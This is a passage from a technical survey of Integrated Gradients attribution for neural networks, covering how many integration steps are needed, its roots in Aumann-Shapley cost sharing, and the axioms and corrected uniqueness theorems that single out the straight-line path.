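A toy loan network from their paper has the output ReLU(−1.7a + s + 3), where a is the applicant's age and s is income in thousands of dollars. Suppose the baseline is a 20-year-old earning $30,000 and the input is a 30-year-old earning $50,000. The value entering the ReLU rises from −1 to 2 along the path, crossing zero at α = 1/3. Before that point both gradients are 0, and after it they are −1.7 for age and 1 for income. The exact attributions are 10 × (−1.7) × 2/3 ≈ −11.3 for age and 20 × 1 × 2/3 ≈ 13.3 for income. They add up to 2, the change in output.

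In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. In practice most ReLUs never switch along the line, and the algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used it to test the usual check on three image classifiers, with a black baseline and the test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. For each image, they chose a step count at which the attributions approximately added up to the change in output, then compared those attributions with exact IG. In a second experiment, they counted the steps needed to reduce the error to 5%.

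| Network | Mean relative error after the usual check | Average number of linear pieces | Steps for 5% error, left endpoint | Right endpoint | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The usual check therefore accepted attributions that were wrong by a quarter on two networks and by nearly half on the third. The step counts in the table are somewhat too low because the averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps. Some images gave accurate results by luck. For example, five steps might come close to the exact answer while four or six were far off. To exclude such cases, Sotoudeh and Thakur required the error to stay below 5% for up to five further steps.

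The trapezoid rule needed fewer steps on average than the endpoint rules for all three networks, although it did worse on some images for each network. A few hundred steps were enough for lines with thousands of pieces, presumably because most bends change the gradient only slightly. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoid rule and suggest first running the exact method on a test set to find how many steps a given network needs.

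Their algorithm does not extend to networks with smooth components, such as the softmax inside a Transformer, because the gradient there is not constant on any piece. Feng and colleagues instead design a graph network, for classifying molecules and other graphs, that is easy to integrate. It replaces each ReLU with a quadratic function, so its output is a polynomial in the features. Each block at most doubles the degree, so after four blocks the output has degree at most 16. Its slope along the line has degree at most 15, so eight Gauss-Legendre points integrate it exactly. With eight points, the gap fell to rounding error. The network was less accurate than a standard one on four of five benchmarks, by less than one percentage point, and more accurate on the fifth. The integral is guaranteed to be exact only for the network's raw scores, not its probabilities, because the softmax is not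 a polynomial.

### Bends, smoothing and uneven steps

If the slope jumps by J at a single bend, a right-endpoint sum uses the wrong slope for at most one step, so its error is at most J × |xᵢ − x'ᵢ|/m. The midpoint and trapezoid rules halve this bound, but doubling the number of steps m still only halves it. Larger jumps need more steps for the same accuracy, and a deep network may have thousands of bends on one line.

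Replacing each ReLU with softplus turns every jump in slope into a gradual change. For the function h with baseline 0 and input 3, the exact attribution is 1, but five midpoint steps give 1.2. With softplus at β = 5, the exact attribution is 1.001 and the same five steps give 1.004. With β = 50, the slope changes so abruptly that the change falls between two sample points, and the five steps give 1.196, hardly better than with the ReLU. Smoothing therefore helps only if the change in slope is wide enough for the steps to sample it.

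*Explaining Explanations* contains a related theorem for Integrated Hessians, an extension of IG that uses second derivatives to attribute the output to pairs of features. For a one-layer network, the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to β², so halving β cuts this bound to a quarter. The theorem does not cover IG itself, but the paper also shows that smoothing makes the gradients along the line point in more similar directions, which should help IG as well.

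The smoothing needs no retraining, but it changes the model. At β = 5, the value of h at the bend falls from 1 to 0.86. The attributions then add up to the change in the smoothed network's output, so users should check that this change is close to the original network's.

Spacing the steps unevenly doesn't change the model, and it can reduce the number of steps needed when the output levels off early, as GoogLeNet's usually did by α = 0.2. If the gradient were constant after that point, 20 steps before it and one after it would match the accuracy of 100 equal steps. Real gradients vary more than that, so the saving would be smaller. Placing steps where the output changes fastest has the same weakness as the completeness gap. For F = h(x₁) − h(x₂), the output never changes along the line, so this rule would not put extra steps near the bend.

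Achara and colleagues reduced computation by using more steps for some baselines than for others. For one prompt with 128 baselines, they used 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradients, 28% of what 2,048 steps for every baseline would need. The largest gap for any baseline was 0.025. They never ran all 128 baselines at 2,048 steps, so the accuracy lost, if any, is unknown.

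### How many steps are enough?

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for their translation system because the network was highly nonlinear. More recently, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, used 64 steps to measure the contributions of neurons in a small classifier of handwritten digits, while Achara and colleagues needed 512 to 2,048 for a language model with three billion parameters. The researchers used different models and different standards of accuracy, so these numbers are not directly comparable, but they do suggest that a step count that works for a small classifier is a poor guide for a large language model.

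Using more steps does not necessarily improve an explanation's score on tests of faithfulness. Feng and colleagues compared exact attributions with ordinary IG at 50 points on the same polynomial networks. They removed or kept the highest-ranked nodes of each graph and measured the change in the predicted probability, and the two methods scored almost the same. This result does not show that 50 steps are enough for a ReLU network. The polynomial networks were smooth, so 50 points probably left little error, and the test used only the ranking of the nodes, which can be right even when the attribution values are wrong.

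Numerical precision is a separate limitation. Achara and colleagues ran a calculation on a seven-billion-parameter model that produced infinite or undefined values in one 16-bit number format and ordinary values in another. They used 32-bit precision for their most careful IG calculations.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies that includes the number of steps and the approximation error. Their sample entry for an image classifier reports 200 steps, with an error below 1% relative to a run with 2,000. This comparison is more informative than the gap alone because it checks the attributions themselves, not just their sum. A tenfold increase is also safer than doubling, since on h(x₁) − h(x₂), going from five right-endpoint steps to ten changes nothing, while going to fifty reveals most of the error.

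## Path methods and their origin in cost sharing

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but a curved path between them also gives attributions that add up to the change in output. Economists had studied this family of methods as a way to divide shared costs before anyone applied it to neural networks.

### The Aumann-Shapley rule

In a cost-sharing problem, n participants demand quantities x₁, …, xₙ of some service, and a cost function C gives the total cost C(x). A cost-sharing rule divides this total among them. Economists usually assume that C(0) = 0, that C is non-decreasing (more demand never lowers the total), and that no share is negative.

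Suppose two departments share a computing centre. Department 1 uses x₁ = 10 hours and department 2 uses x₂ = 20, and the cost in dollars is C = 6x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂, where the last term is the cost of congestion. The total is 60 + 40 + 200 = $300. Charging each department its marginal cost for every hour, the rate at which the total rises with its own hours, would collect far more than this. Department 1 would pay 6 + x₂ = $26 an hour and department 2 would pay 2 + x₁ = $12 an hour, for a total of $260 + $240 = $500.

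The Aumann-Shapley rule instead charges each department its average marginal cost as all demands grow from zero in fixed proportions. Department 1's marginal cost rises steadily from $6 to $26 and averages $16. Department 2's rises from $2 to $12 and averages $7. The bills are $160 and $140, which add up to $300.

Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, write the price of good i as

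pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ (tx) dt,

and participant i pays pᵢxᵢ. This is the IG formula with a baseline of zero, while marginal-cost pricing corresponds to multiplying the gradient by the input. They suggest imagining that the producer makes the whole order gradually, always in the same proportions, and charges for each small batch at its current marginal cost. The rule takes its name from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, whose 1974 theory of games with infinitely many tiny players lies behind it. Cornell University adopted it for its internal telephone bills.

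### From costs to other functions

Six years before the IG paper, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) extended these ideas from costs to functions in general in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. In one example, a firm imports a good and spends a × p × c, where a is the amount, p the foreign price and c the exchange rate. Between two quarters, a rises from 4 to 5, p from 1 to 12 and c from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Manufacturing controls the amount and procurement negotiates the price, so the firm wants to know how much of the extra 86 each department caused.

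Multiplying each change by the corresponding partial derivative at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, a total of 130.5. Using the average partial derivative along the straight line between the two quarters instead gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, a total of 86.

The example differs from cost sharing because the variables start from last quarter's values rather than zero. Sun and Sundararajan also drop the requirement that the function be non-decreasing. A negative share of a bill makes little sense, but a negative attribution can mean that a variable lowered the result. Dropping this requirement later caused problems for the theory of IG.

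### Paths and averages of paths

A path is a function γ(t) that starts at the baseline, γ(0) = x', and ends at the explained input, γ(1) = x. The path method for γ gives feature i the attribution

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt,

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i moves. On the straight line this speed is always xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which moves outside the integral and gives the IG formula. On a monotone path no feature ever reverses direction, although one feature may wait while another moves.

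For a smooth model, every path method satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, for the same reasons as IG. An ensemble of path methods, which averages the attributions over a probability distribution on paths, satisfies them too. The distribution may change with x and x', but must not depend on the model. If a method chose different paths for F, G and F + G, linearity would generally fail, because the attributions for F and G would not add up to those for F + G.

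The product F = x₁x₂ shows how much the path matters. On a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attribution to x₁ is the area of the unit square below the path, and the attribution to x₂ is the area above it, as in the earlier example from Lerma and Lucas. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, so each small step in x₁ adds a thin vertical strip below the path, and each small step in x₂ adds a thin horizontal strip above it.

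| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution of x₁ (area below) | Attribution of x₂ (area above) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ moves first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Along the curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ moves first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

Different paths can therefore split the same change in any proportion, and the four axioms do not favour one split over another. Different ensembles can also give the same split for this function. One that moves x₂ first with probability 1/3 and x₁ first with probability 2/3 gives (1/3, 2/3), the same as the curve. Sun and Sundararajan prove that for all multilinear functions, in which no term has a feature raised to a power above one, every path method gives the same attributions as some average of paths that move one feature at a time.

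### Friedman's theorem

Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that path methods are essentially the only option in cost sharing. The theorem covers cost functions that are continuously differentiable, non-decreasing and zero when demand is zero, and rules that never give a negative share. Such a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. (Friedman uses a weaker form of linearity, which only requires the shares for a sum of two cost functions to be the sum of the shares for each.)

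One can understand the theorem informally by picturing a current flowing from zero to x. Linearity and dummy imply that a participant's share can depend on the cost function only through that participant's own marginal cost. Shares also can't be negative, so each must be a weighted sum of marginal costs at points between zero and x, with nonnegative weights. Completeness has to hold for every cost function, so the weights for different participants must fit together like a steady current that enters at zero and leaves at x, with no gain or loss on the way. Since no weight is negative, the current never flows back towards lower demand, so one can separate it into threads that are each a monotone path.

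### Why the 2017 uniqueness claim is false

Sundararajan and colleagues cited this theorem to support the claim that, for neural networks, path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They offered no separate proof, arguing that cost sharing is the same mathematical problem with the baseline fixed at zero. In 2011, Sundararajan and Sun had written only that they "suspect" a version of Friedman's theorem holds for attribution.

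Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim is false. They took "path methods" to mean ensembles of monotone path methods, as in Friedman's theorem. Some differences between the two settings are harmless. For example, one can shift a non-zero baseline to zero and subtract the model's output at the baseline. The important difference is that a model's output can fall as well as rise, so an attribution method must be able to give negative attributions. Friedman's theorem excludes non-monotone paths only because they can produce negative shares. Once negative attributions are allowed, the four axioms do not exclude such paths.

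Their counterexamples use paths that double back. One path of this kind goes once around the unit square before travelling from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along two of its sides. For F = x₁x₂, it gives these attributions:

| Leg of the path | Slope for the moving feature | Added to x₁ | Added to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | x₂ = 1 | −1 | 0 |
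| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | −1 | 2 |

The total is 1, as completeness requires, and the other three axioms hold as they do for any path. But inside the square, the product never decreases when either feature increases, so its slopes are at least zero. The speeds along a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are also at least zero, so no attribution can be negative, and averaging over monotone paths cannot produce −1. The method therefore satisfies all four axioms but is not an ensemble of monotone path methods.

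The path in the table follows the lower-right sides of the square, returns along the upper-left sides, and then repeats the first route. Its attributions are therefore twice those of the lower-right route minus those of the upper-left route, or 2 × (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). More generally, any weighted combination of path methods satisfies the four axioms as long as the weights add up to 1, even if some are negative.

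Lundstrom and colleagues found the same error in two papers from 2020, one by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan and one by Sundararajan and Najmi. Both papers add affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units or zero point leave its attribution unchanged. This axiom doesn't exclude the loop, because one can stretch the same loop to fit the box between any baseline and input. Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that any method satisfying linearity and affine scale invariance amounts to the difference between two valid cost-sharing solutions. For a model with one feature, the rule that assigns it F(x') − F(x) satisfies both axioms, but it would give a negative share of any positive cost, which a valid cost-sharing solution can't do.

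### Repairing the theorem with non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no attribution may be negative, because no feature has lowered the output by moving. The loop violates this axiom because it gives x₁ an attribution of −1 for the product.

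With this addition, they prove that a method for continuously differentiable models satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. (Implementation invariance holds automatically, because they define a method as acting on functions and not on networks.) One direction is easy, since monotone paths never give a negative attribution to a non-decreasing function. The other direction reduces the problem to Friedman's theorem:

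1. Show that only the model's behaviour in the box between x' and x matters. If G and H agree there, both G − H and H − G are constant in the box and therefore non-decreasing. Neither can have a negative attribution, but by linearity their attributions are opposites, so all of them are zero.
2. Shift the features so that the baseline is at zero, reverse the direction of any feature that decreases from baseline to input, and subtract the output at the baseline.
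3. Add a linear term c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ to F. The slopes of F are bounded in the box, so large enough coefficients make the sum non-decreasing, and Friedman's theorem applies to it.
4. Subtract the linear term's attributions. By dummy, linearity and completeness, feature i gets cᵢ times its change in value, which is also what every path method gives it. The remainder is an ensemble of monotone path methods for F itself.

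For example, F = x₁(1 − x₂) falls when x₂ rises, so it is not a valid cost function. Adding x₂ gives a function that never decreases inside the unit square. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives this sum the attributions (1/2, 1/2). Subtracting the added term's attributions, (0, 1), leaves (1/2, −1/2), the IG attributions for F.

Both the axiom and the linear trick have precedents in economics. Samet and Tauman allowed costs that fall as well as rise, and required non-negative prices only when the cost function is non-decreasing up to the quantities produced. In one proof, they also added small linear terms to make functions non-decreasing. Sun and Sundararajan used a similar axiom, conditional nonnegativity, in their uniqueness theorem. The 2017 paper included no such axiom.

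Large networks are hardly ever non-decreasing in all their features, so non-decreasing positivity rarely constrains them directly. Like dummy, it gets its strength from being combined with linearity, which lets a condition on simple functions constrain the attributions for complicated ones. The repaired theorem does not specify which paths to use, or even require a method to use similar paths for similar inputs, so selecting the straight line takes further axioms.

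### What remains open

Another way to save the original claim might be to keep the four axioms and let "path methods" include non-monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that this works if the paths in an ensemble have bounded length. The condition is necessary because the average attribution can otherwise be infinite. For the product x₁x₂, each clockwise loop around the unit square adds 1 to the attribution of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂. If an ensemble makes two loops with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the average attribution of x₁, so the total is infinite.

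The conjecture probably needs another condition, at least for smooth models. For a model with two features, we can modify IG by adding the mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ at the baseline to the attribution of x₁ and subtracting it from that of x₂. All four axioms still hold, because the sum of the attributions does not change, the extra term is linear in F, and it is zero whenever F does not depend on one of the features. But if F = x₁ sin(kx₂)/k, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the slope with respect to x₁ is never larger than 1/k, so for large k any ensemble of paths of bounded length gives x₁ an attribution close to 0. The modified method gives x₁ an attribution close to 1, because the mixed derivative at the baseline is 1 for every k. A requirement that small slopes produce small attributions would exclude this method.

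### Networks with kinks

The repaired theorem assumes a continuously differentiable model, which excludes ReLU networks. Lundstrom and colleagues extend it to networks that combine ReLU or max operations with very smooth (real-analytic) layers. If a method satisfies the theorem's four axioms, its attributions for such a network come from the same ensemble of monotone paths that it uses for smooth models. This requires that the method be defined for the network and that almost none of its paths lie on kinks for a positive fraction of their length. The proof approximates the network's slope for one feature from below and from above with smooth functions. Non-decreasing positivity keeps the attributions in the same order as the slopes, so the network's attribution lies between two sequences that converge to the same value.

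The theorem does not cover max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has a kink at every point of that line. Economists faced the same difficulty with cost functions, because the cheapest production technology often switches abruptly as quantities change. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, extends the Aumann-Shapley rule to such functions. At each point on the line, the extended rule takes the slopes just off the line in a random direction and averages them over all directions. For the maximum, half of the directions lead to the side where only x₁ matters and half to the side where only x₂ matters, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). Replacing the ReLU with softplus gives the same result.

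Haimanko proves that this is the only rule satisfying five standard cost-sharing axioms for non-decreasing, continuous, piecewise-linear cost functions. A network of ReLUs and linear layers also computes a continuous, piecewise-linear function, but one that can decrease. Adding a linear term would presumably extend the result to such networks.

### Conductance and paths that turn back

Non-monotone paths may seem like a mathematical curiosity, but they arise naturally when one attributes a prediction to neurons inside a network. The earlier breakdown of IG gave the part IGᵢⱼ of feature i's attribution that passes through hidden neuron j. Adding these parts over all input features gives a total for neuron j, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call its conductance. With F(x) = G(H(x)) as before, the formula is

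Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂Hⱼ)(∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα.

The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x').

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that conductance is itself a path method. By the chain rule, the sum over i of (∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) is the speed at which neuron j's value changes as the input moves along the straight line. The formula therefore simplifies to

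Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂Hⱼ)(dHⱼ/dα) dα,

which is the path-method formula with the hidden layer as the input. The path consists of the values that the layer takes as the network's input moves from x' to x. Although the input moves in a straight line, the hidden values usually do not, and as Lundstrom and colleagues point out, the path may not be monotone.

For example, suppose a network has one input x, which moves from 0 to 1, and two hidden values, H₁ = x − 2ReLU(x − 1/2) and H₂ = x. As x increases, H₁ rises from 0 to 1/2 and then returns to 0. Let the output be H₁H₂, which is 0 at both ends. The rise in H₁ contributes 1/8 to its conductance and the fall contributes −3/8, because H₂ is larger during the fall. The conductance of H₁ is therefore −1/4, and that of H₂ is 1/4.

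If H₁ and H₂ were input features and the path were a straight line between their first and last values, both attributions would be 0. Conductance gives H₁ a negative value even though H₁ starts and ends at 0 and the output never decreases in either hidden value. Conductance therefore violates non-decreasing positivity when used to attribute the output to the hidden layer. This is not necessarily a fault, because the network determines how its hidden values move together, and a straight line between those values may pass through combinations that no input on the original line produces. Non-decreasing positivity is therefore easier to defend for input features than for hidden neurons.

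Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet with 100 ImageNet photographs. They measured it for filters, groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions. When they switched off filters in order of conductance, starting with the highest, the predicted class changed after an average of 3.7 filters out of several thousand. Only three images required more than ten. They compared conductance with internal influence, an earlier measure that averages ∂G/∂Hⱼ along the line but leaves out how much the neuron's value changes. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images.

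In another test, Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters one at a time and compared the drop in the class score with each filter's importance. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for the simpler product of gradient and activation. They argue that the test favours the simpler measure because removing one filter is much like taking a single large step along the gradient. When they used the ten highest-ranked filters to train small classifiers, the average accuracy was 81.6% for conductance and 76.0% for gradient times activation.

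Their program needed custom gradient operations and ran slowly, so they used only 100 images. The path formula avoids this by multiplying each neuron's gradient by the change in its value since the previous step, which takes about as much computation as ordinary IG. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tried it on a classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons that had changed most, reset them to their baseline values, and checked how well the neurons' scores predicted the resulting change in output. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was about 256 for conductance and 255 for the gradient at the input times the neuron's change in value, so following the path made no real difference. DeepLIFT with its default settings had an error of 146 and ran in 15 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for ten-step conductance.

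## Axioms that single out the straight line

Completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity narrow the choice to averages over monotone paths, but leave open which paths to use. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues presented a theorem that IG, which uses the straight-line path, is the only path method that preserves symmetry between interchangeable features. The theorem is false as stated, but later work has found other axioms that lead to the straight line.

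### The symmetry theorem and its counterexamples

The proof uses an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. If the path between them is not the diagonal, then at some point one feature, say x₁, is larger than another, say x₂. The proof constructs a function that changes along the path only while x₁ is larger, and there it multiplies the two features. The slope with respect to each feature grows with the value of the other, so x₂ has the steeper slope and gets more than half of the change. But the function is symmetric in the two features, so a symmetry-preserving method must split the change equally. This is why the curve x₂ = x₁², on which x₁ is larger everywhere between the endpoints, gave x₁ only 1/3 of the product earlier.

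Lerma and Lucas noticed that the function in the 2017 proof had conflicting definitions in some regions, but this was easy to fix. The serious problem is that symmetry applies only when two features share both their input value and their baseline value, so the proof does not cover two pixels of different brightness. Because a path method may use a different path for each pair of endpoints, the proof shows only that the path from all zeros to all ones must be the diagonal.

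Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple counterexample, in which feature i follows

γᵢ(t) = x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²).

The exponent is the square of the distance that the feature travels. Two features with the same endpoints therefore move together, and the method preserves symmetry. Features that travel different distances do not keep pace. For F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 0.5) with baseline (0, 0), the path is x₁ = t and x₂ = 0.5 × t^0.25, so x₂ is already halfway to its final value when t = 1/16. The attributions are

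A₁ = ∫₀¹ 0.5 t^0.25 dt = 0.4 and A₂ = ∫₀¹ t × 0.125 t^(−0.75) dt = 0.1.

IG gives 0.25 to each feature. Both answers add up to 0.5, the change in output.

Lerma and Lucas had already published a counterexample, which bends the line by adding a quadratic term. Its paths are not monotone when the two features have very different values, although Lerma and Lucas say they are. On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), for example, x₁ first decreases. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it. That is a fair practical judgement, but it rests on a preference for simple paths rather than on symmetry.

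Strengthening the symmetry axiom still doesn't single out the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a version that also covers features with different values. If two features are interchangeable in the model, swapping their values must swap their attributions. A method can satisfy this axiom and still differ from IG. Suppose it uses the straight line everywhere except from (1, 0) to (2, 1), where it moves x₁ first, and from (0, 1) to (1, 2), where it moves x₂ first. For the model x₁x₂, it gives attributions of (0, 2) and (2, 0) respectively, while IG gives (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). The stronger axiom only requires the attributions in the two cases to mirror each other, so it allows this method.

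### Adding affine scale invariance

The curved path above fails a different test, which is that attributions should not depend on the units of the features. For the input (1, 0.5), the path gives attributions of (0.4, 0.1). If we measure x₂ in units half as large, the input becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes x₁x₂/2, so the prediction is unchanged. But both features now travel a distance of 1, so the path is straight and the attributions become (0.25, 0.25).

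Affine scale invariance forbids this. It requires attributions to stay the same when a feature changes unit or zero point, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the input, baseline and model change to match. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry-preservation. The proof rescales each feature that differs between baseline and input so that it goes from 0 to 1. These features then have the same endpoints, so symmetry-preservation forces the path to be the diagonal. The path remains a straight line after converting back to the original units.

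Affine scale invariance is a reasonable requirement because the choice of units should not affect the explanation of a model's prediction. Users also have to convert the baseline when they change units. A baseline of 0 is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, so leaving it at 0 changes the comparison. The axiom covers only changes of units and zero points, not a switch to a logarithmic scale, which would bend the line.

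The restriction to a single path is harder to justify. Baseline Shapley, the main alternative, switches features from their baseline value to their input value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each switch. It satisfies both axioms, but the restriction excludes it because it averages over many paths. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives x₁ the entire output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller feature along the whole line. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both have switched. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this exception in 2017 and called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

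Their objections to baseline Shapley were mostly practical. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 features, so switching them on one at a time in even a single order takes about 10,000 evaluations of the network, far more than IG usually needs. They also suspected that images with only some pixels switched on would look unlike the training data and distort the attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn likewise justify using a single path because it takes little computation. That is a good reason to use IG, but it doesn't make the attributions more accurate.

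### Proportionality

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove three characterisations that do not assume a path. One uses proportionality, which requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of its features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. IG splits this into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

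Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that IG is the only method that satisfies proportionality, linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Their proof treated models as differences of cost functions, the step in which Lundstrom and colleagues found the error described earlier. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument with the axiom of non-decreasing positivity, proving that IG is the only method that satisfies it along with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Their proof extends a 1999 theorem by Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin from cost functions to models by adding a linear term, as in the repair of Friedman's theorem.

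It may seem surprising that a rule about sums can determine the attributions for every model. The reason is that other functions can be built from powers of sums. For example,

x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²].

At (3, 1), proportionality splits (x₁ + x₂)² = 16 into 12 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The term x₁² = 9 belongs entirely to x₁, and x₂² = 1 to x₂. By linearity, the attributions for the product x₁x₂ are (12 − 9)/2 = 1.5 and (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, the same as IG. Any polynomial can be broken up similarly into functions of weighted sums of its variables, and affine scale invariance extends proportionality to those weighted sums.

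Proportionality makes sense when investors pool their money. If the return depends only on the total, every dollar should earn the same. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems at first to suit cost sharing better than machine learning. The case for it is stronger than this suggests, because together with affine scale invariance it covers any function of a weighted sum. Logistic regression is such a function, since it adds the terms wᵢxᵢ and a constant, then converts the result into a probability. Proportionality makes the attributions proportional to these terms, which are the natural attributions for a linear model.

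Proportionality can produce impossibly large attributions when the terms have opposite signs. Suppose that the constant is 0 and the terms are 10 and −9, with a baseline of zero. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731, a change of 0.231. Proportionality and completeness then require attributions of 2.31 and −2.08, although no feature can change a probability by more than 1. Baseline Shapley gives 0.615 and −0.384. In cost sharing, no share can exceed the total because none is negative. Attributing the raw score instead of the probability avoids the problem here, since IG then returns 10 and −9.

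### Symmetric monotonicity

Another characterisation compares attributions per unit of movement, Aᵢ/(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), which for IG is the average slope along the line. Monotonicity requires that if feature i's slope is at least as large in model G as in model F everywhere between baseline and input, its per-unit attribution is also at least as large in G. Symmetric monotonicity extends this to different features. If the slope of F with respect to xᵢ never exceeds the slope of G with respect to xⱼ, then feature i's per-unit attribution in F must not exceed feature j's in G. A feature that stays at its baseline value must get zero attribution.

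H. Peyton Young used this principle in 1985 to characterise the Aumann-Shapley rule in economics. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adapt Young's proof and show that IG is the only method for real-analytic models that satisfies symmetric monotonicity, completeness, dummy and linearity. For ReLU networks, they either add non-decreasing positivity or state symmetric monotonicity in terms of small finite changes instead of slopes.

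The key step is to compare two functions that have the same slope in different features. The slope of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is also the slope of x₂²/2 with respect to x₂. Symmetric monotonicity therefore gives x₁ in the product the same per-unit attribution as x₂ in x₂²/2. Since x₂²/2 depends only on x₂, that feature gets the full value, or x₂/2 per unit. So x₁ gets x₁x₂/2 from the product, and completeness gives the other half to x₂. Repeating this step determines the attributions for every product of powers, and linearity extends the result to every polynomial. For other models, the proof uses polynomials whose slopes lie just above and just below the model's slope, so by monotonicity the model's attribution lies between theirs.

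A geometric argument also shows why the axiom leads to the straight line. On a monotone path, a feature's per-unit attribution is an average of its slope, with weights that depend on where along the path the feature moves. Every average of monotone paths, including baseline Shapley, therefore satisfies ordinary monotonicity. The symmetric version also requires the weights to be the same for all features, so each feature must cover the same fraction of its distance at the same time, as on the straight line.

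The comparison between features is therefore the part of the axiom that singles out IG. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the two slopes are equal everywhere, so symmetric monotonicity requires equal per-unit attributions. IG gives 36 for both features, while baseline Shapley gives 34 and 46. The same reasoning applies to any function of a sum, so symmetric monotonicity implies proportionality and has the same problem with probabilities. It is natural to require ordinary monotonicity of an explanation, but less clear why a model's responses to age and blood pressure should be averaged over the same points.

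### Monomials and continuity

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) introduced the remaining characterisation, which fixes the attributions for monomials (products of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂) and extends them to other functions. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 2), x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ rises from 0 to 2¹⁰¹. At every point on the straight line, x₁ contributes 100 times as much to the rise as x₂, because its exponent is 100 times as large. IG therefore gives 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, while baseline Shapley gives half to each.

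The theorem says that IG is the only linear method that splits monomials in proportion to their exponents and satisfies a continuity condition. The condition concerns the model's Taylor approximations, which are polynomials built from its derivatives at the baseline. As these include more terms, their attributions must converge to the attributions for the model itself. (The 2025 statement of the theorem leaves out linearity, but the 2023 version includes it. The proof needs it, because a Taylor approximation is a sum of monomials.)

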